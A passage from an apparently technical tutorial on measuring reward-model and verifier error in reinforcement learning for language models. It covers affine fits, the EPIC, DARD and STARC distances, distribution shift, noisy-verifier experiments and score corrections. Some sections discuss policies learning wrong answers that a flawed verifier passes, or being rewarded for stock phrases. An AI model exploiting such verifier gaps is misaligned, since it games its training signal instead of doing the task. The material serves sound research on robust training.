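If training stops at a policy whose predicted return is δ below the model's maximum, the limit rises by δ/a.

In a one-step choice the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears and the limit is 2ε/a. The best option's prediction is at least ar₁ + b − ε, and a rival's is at most ar₂ + b + ε, so the best option stays ahead if

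a(r₁ − r₂) > 2ε.

In the table, the best outcome leads by 1, so the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.4. The best outcome would still score highest even if its score were too low by the full 0.2 and its closest rival's were too high by 0.2. The guarantee holds for any line, not just the least-squares one, so one can choose the line that minimizes ε/a. Here a slope of 0.533 reduces the largest residual from 0.2 to 0.167 and the limit on regret from 0.8 to 0.63.

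The same residuals are more likely to change the ranking when the scale is small. If the scale in the example were 0.2, with the same residuals, outcome 4 would get 11.0 and outcome 5 would get 10.9, so the model would rank the wrong one higher. Multiplying all the scores by a constant afterwards doesn't help, because it enlarges the residuals as much as the scale.

Residuals can also cause more regret over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, a residual of at most 0.01 and a scale of 0.5, the regret is at most 4. This is a modest loss if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the highest possible return is then 100. With a scale of 0.05, the limit rises to 40.

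The guarantee requires a limit on the residual for every outcome the two policies could reach. A sample cannot establish that limit, because even if a hundred sampled responses have small residuals, the next could have a large one.

### Why squared error and ranking accuracy mislead

Mean squared error penalises harmless rescaling, as the fall from 72.8 to 0.02 shows. It can also be small even when one reward completely reverses another, as in the earlier example of a tiny reward and its negative. If the five true rewards are multiplied by 0.01 and by −0.01, the mean squared difference between the two sets is only 0.0044.

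Ranking accuracy has the opposite fault, because it ignores the gaps between values. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three options with true values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. The ranking is perfect, but the scores and true values order some gambles differently, as with the earlier predictions of 1, 4 and 5. Fitting a line reveals the problem, since the best fit has a scale of 2 and residuals of 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. Regret is therefore at most 2 × 0.67/2 = 0.67. This is less than the best option's lead of 1, so choosing the option with the highest score still gives the best one.

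The same paper tests a cruder check, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. The scores came from comparing the probabilities a language model assigned to each token of a response when given different hints about the solution. On competition mathematics, the AUC was 0.505, about as good as guessing, and adding the scores to training cut accuracy from 64.2% to between 24.2% and 33.9%. With another model on biology questions, a related score had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, and training on it improved held-out accuracy by about 27%. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore a good reason to reject a score, but a high AUC doesn't establish that the gaps between scores are the right size.

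Correlation is better than either measure because it ignores scale and offset but not the gaps. It is 0.98 for the five outcomes in the table. However, it averages over all outcomes, and the choice depends on the few at the top. In the version with a scale of 0.2, the correlation is still 0.89 even though the model picks the wrong outcome.

### Comparing rewards over many steps

In a task with many steps, we can reject a harmless model if we judge it by fitting a line to the rewards, because potential shaping looks like residual error. In the earlier example with states A and B, the harmful model added 3 to every reward in A, and its rewards have a correlation of 0.25 with the true rewards across the four possible moves. The harmless model, whose error was potential shaping, has a correlation of only 0.02.

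Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this with a distance called EPIC, which removes shaping before it compares rewards. Let m(s) be the average reward for going from state s to a randomly chosen next state with a randomly chosen action, and let m be the average of m(s) over all states. EPIC replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm.

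Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) from R(s, a, s′) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) cancels the effect of the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes what remains of the average potential.

For staying in A, the true reward is 1, the averages are m(A) = 0.5 and m = 0.75, and γ is 0.9, so the standardised reward is

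1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.275.

Under the shaped model the reward is 4, m(A) is 17 and m is 2.25, which gives

4 + 0.9 × 17 − 17 − 0.9 × 2.25 = 0.275.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardised rewards, which removes the scale, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The table gives the results with all four moves weighted equally.

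| | True reward | 3 added in A | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.275 | 1.625 | 0.275 |
| Move from A to B | −0.275 | −1.625 | −0.275 |
| Stay in B | 1.225 | −0.125 | 1.225 |
| Move from B to A | −1.225 | 0.125 | −1.225 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| EPIC distance from the true reward | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |

EPIC's averages include moves that the environment doesn't allow, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that such moves never appear in a learned reward model's training data, so its predictions for them are unreliable. Their distance, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics instead, and otherwise follows the same steps as EPIC.

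STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that also removes redistribution over next states. One version picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with

the expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′),

where V(s) is the value of state s under that policy and the expectation is over next states. This is the action's advantage under the fixed policy. The method then divides all these numbers by a measure of their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, and measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use another version. Among all the rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, and it halves the final distance so that it runs from 0 to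 1.

With two states, each reachable from the other, DARD and the random-policy version of STARC give the same standardised rewards as EPIC. They differ when some moves are impossible or have uncertain outcomes.

### What the distances guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the model's best policy is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards and D is the EPIC distance. K depends on the transitions used to compute the distance. It has to be large enough that K times the share of each transition in that sample is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the sample covers all transitions equally, K can be as large as the number of possible transitions. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, that gives K = 400 and a limit of 64,000 times ‖R‖₂D, which is informative only for extremely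 small distances.

Skalse and colleagues criticise this guarantee for measuring regret against ‖R‖₂. A large potential can make a reward function's values huge without changing how much policies differ in return, so a regret that is tiny compared with ‖R‖₂ may be most of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. They measure regret against that difference instead, and prove that no EPIC guarantee of this kind is possible. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically whatever the dynamics.

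For STARC they prove a guarantee in the form they want. If the model rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is the same for all pairs of rewards in a given environment. This covers any two policies, so it also applies when training stops early. There is a matching lower limit too. For some pair of policies, following the model's preference loses at least a fixed multiple of d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors. But U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, so no single threshold, such as 0.1, is safe everywhere.

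| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes potential shaping | yes | yes | yes |
| Removes redistribution over next states | no | no | yes |
| Information needed about the dynamics | none | a transition model | samples and a value estimate |
| Limits on regret | upper, relative to ‖R‖₂ | none proved | upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |

A result that depends on the dynamics of one environment need not hold in another. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid that have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends. If the floor is slippery, the best policies differ, because one reward penalizes a fall enough to make a detour worthwhile. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it gives these rewards a distance of 0.27 whether or not the floor is slippery. STARC has to be computed again when the dynamics change.

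STARC also needs an estimate of the fixed policy's value, which in large environments usually means training a neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this brings back much of the computation that comparing rewards directly should avoid. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for needing too many transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400, and the missing rewards distort the averages. They propose another distance, with extra averaging terms that tolerate gaps in the data.

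### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance, built by combining different methods of standardising, normalising and comparing rewards. They used random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and measured how closely each distance tracked regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
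| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, using squares | 0.856 |
| STARC, using absolute values | 0.873 |

STARC's way of standardising beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 like-for-like comparisons. The other steps also mattered, as the correlation with regret was only 0.052 when the researchers compared EPIC's standardised rewards by their largest differences instead of their squared differences. The tests used random environments small enough for exact calculation, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to large tasks.

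The researchers also estimated STARC distances, on a scale from 0 to 2, by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the negative of the true reward 1.71 instead of 2. The order is as expected, but the values can't be used as estimates of regret, probably because sampling noise always adds to a sum of absolute differences.

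Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD on learned reward models in a version of the same environment. A model trained on reward values led to an average return of 82.3, while one trained on preferences led to only 32.8. EPIC placed the worse model closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one, but so small a gap is little indication of such a large difference in return. They also found DARD unsuitable when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance at each step, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

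A simpler method is to correlate the total rewards of whole episodes under the two reward functions. Gleave and colleagues found that this can fail when episodes start in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each total. In one test, this method estimated a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. The method removes shaping correctly if all episodes share the same start state and the same end state.

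### Why a good held-out score is not enough

All these measurements describe the reward model on some set of transitions or responses. Optimisation changes that set by moving the policy towards whatever scores well, so the errors that matter are those on outcomes the policy will produce.

To demonstrate the problem, Gleave and colleagues built Mirage, a reward for a maze that matched the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. On data from an agent moving at random, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 of a learned model that trained good policies. On an expert's data the distance was below 0.001, because an expert has no reason to go near the spot. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for the true reward. Mixing the random and expert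 data raised the distance to 0.397, because the mixture contained more trajectories that got round the wall and then strayed.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much a change of distribution can magnify the error of a language model's reward model. Let e be the error on a response and w the probability of that prompt and response under the policy divided by its probability in the reward model's training data. The average error under the policy equals the average of w × e over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

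√(average of w²) × √(average of e²),

with both averages over the training data. The second factor is the root-mean-square error that a held-out test estimates. The first is the coverage factor, C, which is 1 if the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data and larger otherwise.

For example, suppose 1% of the training responses are in an unusual style, and the policy learns to write only in that style, keeping the same mix of responses within it. For those responses w is 100, so the average of w² over the training data is 0.01 × 100² = 100 and C is 10. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the training data then allows an average error of 0.5 under the policy, which is half the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. This worst case occurs if the error is 0.5 on every response in the unusual style and zero on all others. The bound doesn't apply if the policy produces something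 that could never occur in the training data.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. If medical questions make up 10% of the training prompts and 40% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is √(0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.667²) = √2, or about 1.4. Training on more varied prompts would reduce the prompt factor, and training on responses from a more recent policy would reduce the response factor.

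Best-of-N sampling can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the policy being sampled. The response factor is therefore at most √N, or 4 for N = 16, if the reward model's training responses came from that same policy. Reinforcement learning without a strong KL penalty has no such limit.

The bound charges for harmless rescaling, since e is the plain difference between prediction and true reward. But the same argument works with the residual error. In a one-step task, if the root-mean-square residual on the training data is s, the regret of the model's best policy is at most

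(C for that policy + C for the truly best policy) × s/a.

With coverage factors of 3 and 2, a residual of 0.02 and a scale of 0.5, the limit is 0.2. The limit includes the best policy's coverage factor because the model could also underrate what that policy does.

Results from language models also suggest that a test should resemble the intended use. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but that decent ones, scoring from 49.8 to 68.5, all trained policies to a similar level. Policies performed significantly worse if they and their reward models started from different base models or were trained on different prompts. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained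 less than a tenth of the variation in the policies' performance, while their accuracy on CARE, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

The remedy is to collect trusted scores for the policy's own responses at several points in training and refit the line each time. Growing residuals or a falling scale are reasons to stop training or to retrain the reward model. Checking only the policy's final performance is less informative. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. The policy chooses A and looks perfect until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C, the worst option.

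### When only comparisons are available

Trusted reward values may not exist for a reward model that learned from comparisons. As Tang and colleagues note, the training error in their bound is then typically not observable. But judges' mistakes reveal the gaps between rewards, as explained earlier, so one can fit

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r̂₁ − r̂₂)))

to judges' choices, where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the model's scores. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judges and the model is an affine copy of the true reward, k equals 1/a. For the earlier scores of 11.0 and 10.4, a 95% win rate implies a true gap of about 3, so k is about 3/0.6 = 5 and the scale is 0.2.

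The fit needs the same checks as a fitted line. Grouping pairs by score gap and comparing each group's actual win rate with the curve shows whether the score gaps are proportional to the true gaps. Repeating the fit in subgroups shows whether one k suits them all, but detecting a difference in offset also requires comparisons across subgroups, such as a short answer against a long one. Large gaps take many judgements to measure precisely. A 95% win rate in 100 judgements of one pair is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.8, so it is better to compare responses of similar quality and add up the smaller gaps.

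Another option is to ask judges about gambles. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A judge should prefer a guarantee of the middle response to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best and a two-in-three chance of the worst. If a model scores the responses 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has the higher expected score. This method tests the gaps between rewards without assuming a formula for judges' mistakes, although people may find such questions unnatural and answer them inconsistently.

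Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data and measuring other reward models against it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a model 0.05 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Showing that the stand-in is within 0.1 still requires some trusted reward values. They also suggest that when reward models trained by different methods or on different data cluster together, the larger clusters are more likely to be correct. This agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same judges, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

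Demonstrations can also provide information about gaps. Skalse and Abate explain that if an expert's choices exactly follow one of the standard models of noisy decision-making, those choices determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank all policies. But they find that very mild departures from the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The Bradley–Terry fit depends on a similar assumption, so its estimate of the scale is only as reliable as its formula for how judges make mistakes.

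## Random scoring errors

A verifier that makes random mistakes gives some right answers 0 and some wrong ones 1, so no affine function of the true reward fits its individual scores well. Its average score can still be an exact affine function of the true reward, and reinforcement learning depends mostly on average scores.

### Noise that averages to an affine copy

Suppose a verifier passes wrong answers at a fixed rate p and rejects right ones at a fixed rate q. Let the true reward r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers then score p on average and right ones score 1 − q, so

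expected score = p + (1 − p − q)r.

If a scorer passes wrong answers with probability p and fails right answers with probability q, its average score is an affine copy of the true score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), with offset p and scale J = 1 − p − q. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, right answers average 0.7, wrong ones average 0.1, and J is 0.6. J is the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones, which statisticians call Youden's index.

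The formula holds only if the chance of a mistake depends solely on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call such mistakes random in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, and call mistakes systematic if they depend on another property of the response, such as its format. A program that always gives the same response the same mark can still behave like a random verifier, as long as its mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of response.

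Averaging helps in training, where the policy receives many scores, but it doesn't help much when a program picks one response. Suppose a policy is right 10% of the time and the verifier has the error rates above. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier passes 70 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Best-of-N sampling that returns one of the passing responses is therefore wrong 56% of the time, and a larger N doesn't improve this once at least one response passes. Marking every response twice and requiring two passes would cut the figure to 16%, but only if the second marking's errors are independent of the first's, which they aren't if the verifier is a deterministic program.

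### What J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO behaves on average with a noisy verifier. Let s be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. The average score is m = p + Js, and its standard deviation is σ = √(m(1 − m)). GRPO divides by σ, so a right answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ. In the simplest version of their model, s changes at the rate

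η × (J/σ) × s²(1 − s)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, s rises towards 1. If J is zero, s only drifts by chance, and if J is negative, s falls towards 0. A policy that never answers correctly stays at s = 0 whatever J is, because training has no right answers to reinforce.

With p = 0.1, q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, J/σ is 1.22, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the policy learns about 61% as fast. In this model, such noise slows learning but doesn't lower the accuracy that training eventually reaches.

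### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They treated unit test results as the correct marks, then flipped marks at random, independently for each response. Training used 10,239 problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the share was 12.8%.

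| Wrong answers passed (p) | Right answers rejected (q) | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where it should according to the theory. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly complete for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and score zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

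In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, again without a KL penalty. They flipped rewards by question, so all four responses to a flipped question got the opposite reward. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, but accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were flipped.

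Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far less noise. Its accuracy fell to zero when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning before training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different patterns of flips. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with 16 responses to each problem. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a response passed. Without flips, the average score late in training was 0.890. When they flipped whole groups, it was 0.884 with 20% flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The loss at 20% is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

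Flipping single responses did more damage at the same rate. The table gives the best scores on held-out problems at a flip rate of 10%.

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All responses in a group together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Single responses | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The two lower rows come from only one or two runs per model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is good reason to expect one. Flipping a whole group replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. With 20% of groups flipped, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one. Flipping single responses can also create reward differences between responses that are equally correct or incorrect. GRPO normally skips a group in which all 16 responses are wrong, but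 with 10% of single responses flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one is marked correct. If exactly one is, it gets an advantage of almost 4. These false advantages cancel on average, but they make each update noisier.

Lv and colleagues took the opposite view, that flipping the scores of single responses hardly matters and at worst slows convergence. They trained with PPO, which doesn't normalise scores within a group, so the pattern of flips may matter less in their experiments.

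Training in Plesner and colleagues' tests may also have withstood the flips partly because they never changed the penalty for leaving out a code block. A response without one always got −0.25, so the model could learn to present its code properly however noisy the other rewards were. With half of all groups flipped, the best score still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599.

### Why practice departs from the formula

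The prediction that noise only delays learning assumes unlimited training. With a fixed training budget, a delay lowers the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one, so we can't tell from their results whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

With a KL penalty, noise lowers the final accuracy however long training continues, because it shrinks the gap between the responses' expected scores. In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and no normalisation, the better of two responses got 88% of the probability. A verifier with J = 0.6 shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.6, which lowers that share to 77%. Lowering β to 0.3 would bring it back to 88%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO also settles at a lower accuracy, because dividing by the standard deviation of the noisy scores doesn't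 restore the full gap.

Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Those runs had a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no clipping. Clipping, used in PPO and GRPO, removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion since sampling. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of noisy training by about 6 points, so some of the loss may have come from leaving it out.

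Clipping also complicates the argument about flipped groups. Plesner and colleagues show that reversing the sign of an advantage doesn't exactly reverse the clipped objective. The mismatch leaves a pull back towards the policy that generated the responses, but only on tokens whose probabilities have moved beyond the clipping limits. When half of all groups are flipped, the rewards cancel on average, leaving only this pull. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has almost no effect on the average path if each step is small enough.

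Group size matters because the formula describes an average over very many responses. In a group of G responses, the update fluctuates around that average by an amount proportional to 1/√G, so halving the fluctuations takes four times as many responses. When J is small, the signal is weak and random fluctuations can easily exceed it. Larger groups can't average out mistakes that all the responses share. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which verifier failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it.

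J also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but false positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' experiment. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when all the mistakes were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The researchers link this difference to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict faster progress when all the mistakes are false positives, the opposite of what happened.

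The gap J/σ fits the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Passing 70% of the many wrong answers makes the scores vary much more, so dividing by their standard deviation leaves less of the signal. By the same formula, false negatives shrink the gap more once the model solves a problem more than half the time. It seems reasonable to worry more about false positives on hard problems, but not to treat this as a general rule. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but they applied each kind of mistake to a whole group at once. Swapping the rates then leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged (apart from the format penalty), so their test could not show which kind of mistake is worse.

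### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

If rewards are independent of correctness, J is zero and the policy should not improve. Yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition.

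The researchers who found the effect attribute it to clipping. They argue that clipping strengthens whatever the policy already tends to do, and that this model already tended to reason by writing code, which suits such problems.

A second group blames contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

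A third group attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family.

These explanations are partly compatible. Contamination would explain why the gains disappeared on newer problems, but it doesn't explain how random rewards draw out memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

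The dispute weakens the evidence that training tolerates noise. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 stock expressions, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% before declining. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it reached 72.02%, which is barely higher, so most of that gain may not have depended on checking the answers. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A more convincing test of noise would include a run with random rewards, a second family of models, and problems published after the models' training data was collected.

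### Estimating the error rates

A designer cannot determine p and q from training logs, because the average score rises both when the policy gives more right answers and when it gives more wrong answers that pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a designer can observe during training is, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Estimating the rates therefore requires an audit, in which a trusted judge checks a sample of the policy's own responses.

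It is efficient to audit passing and failing responses separately. Suppose the verifier passes 40% of responses, and the judge finds that 25 of 200 passing responses are wrong and 50 of 200 failing ones are right. The shares of all responses are then:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 45% | 50% |

So p is 5/50 = 0.1, q is 15/50 = 0.3 and J is 0.6. The share of wrong answers that pass is p, which is easily confused with the share of passing responses that are wrong, here 12.5%. With samples of this size, the estimate of p could easily be off by 0.03.

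As with a fitted line, the next step is to repeat the estimate within subgroups. If the error rates differ only between questions, right answers still have the highest expected score wherever J is positive. If the rates differ between kinds of response to the same question, the expected score is no longer an affine copy of the true reward. For example, if a verifier passes 90% of right answers written as decimals and 50% of those written as fractions, the policy will learn to write decimals, which may be harmless. A kind of wrong answer that passes more often than right answers is far more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce it.

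A good overall J doesn't rule this out. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. By the formula, both should train a policy well. But the survey also describes a test in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started. Lv and colleagues' policy, in contrast, improved with a verifier that was right only 60% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that real judges' mistakes are less random than artificial flips.

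The audit, like the fitted line, needs to be repeated as the policy changes. In one study in the survey, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### Correcting the scores

If J is zero or negative, the verifier needs replacing. If J is positive and the error rates are the same for every question, longer training or larger groups may be enough. Correction is more useful when the error rates differ between questions, or when the reward is combined with a KL penalty or another reward, so that its scale matters.

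Backward correction undoes the formula by replacing each score with

(score − p)/J.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.17. Right answers then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, as they should. However, the correction magnifies the noise when J is small. At J = 0.1, a single scoring mistake changes the reward by 10.

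Forward correction requires only q. It can give each pass a weight of q and each fail a weight of −(1 − q), here 0.3 and −0.7. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J. This moves the policy away from wrong answers without dividing by J. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates q during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small second verifier.

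Both corrections are affine transformations of the score. If the error rates are the same everywhere, neither changes the average direction of a simple policy-gradient update. Group normalisation would cancel both corrections, so researchers apply them after normalising.

According to the survey, forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 in tests where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Repairing the verifier can work equally well. Having a small model recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

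Correction can fail when the chance of a scoring error depends on which wrong answer the policy gives, as when the answer key contains the policy's own most common mistakes. On those questions, the verifier always passes one common wrong answer and always rejects the right one, so average values of p and q don't describe how it scores either answer. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that earlier training data described as 100% wrong contained many correct labels, which made training look more robust than it was. Answer keys that really were wrong reduced test accuracy by over 9%, and improved algorithms did not prevent this loss. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed on such data even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the answer key.

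Moya and colleagues propose using the audits directly, as an extra training signal about which responses are really correct. At the current policy, their correction makes correct responses more likely and wrongly accepted ones less likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for wrong responses. It worked in their experiments, which included a language model, even though they audited only some of the responses.

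## Predictions that shrink on unfamiliar inputs

A verifier with purely random mistakes gives every right answer the same expected score, however unusual the answer is, but learned reward models often don't. On unfamiliar inputs, those unlike the training data, their predictions tend to move towards a constant, which narrows the gaps between good and bad options. This shrinkage doesn't change the choice if it affects all the options equally, but it can reverse the choice if some options are more familiar than others.

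### How predictions change as inputs become less familiar

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a neural network's predictions often approach the best constant prediction, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. Researchers had usually expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and give wrong answers with high confidence.

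This constant depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average label. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, it is the share of each class in the training data. With the third loss they used, Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, so the best constant is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels.

They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data in various ways.

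| Training data | Unfamiliar test inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | similar photographs with noise and other corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes |
| OfficeHome product pictures | photographs, clip art and paintings |
| BREEDS, living things in 17 classes | other subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS, objects in 26 classes | other subtypes of the same classes |
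| SkinLesionPixels, images of skin lesions | images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |

The image networks were convolutional, in the ResNet and VGG styles, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The score was the classifier's average confidence that the test inputs came from the test set, which is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if the classifier can always separate them. They measured the distance between the networks' predictions and the best constant by squared error for networks trained on squared error, and by KL divergence for the others.

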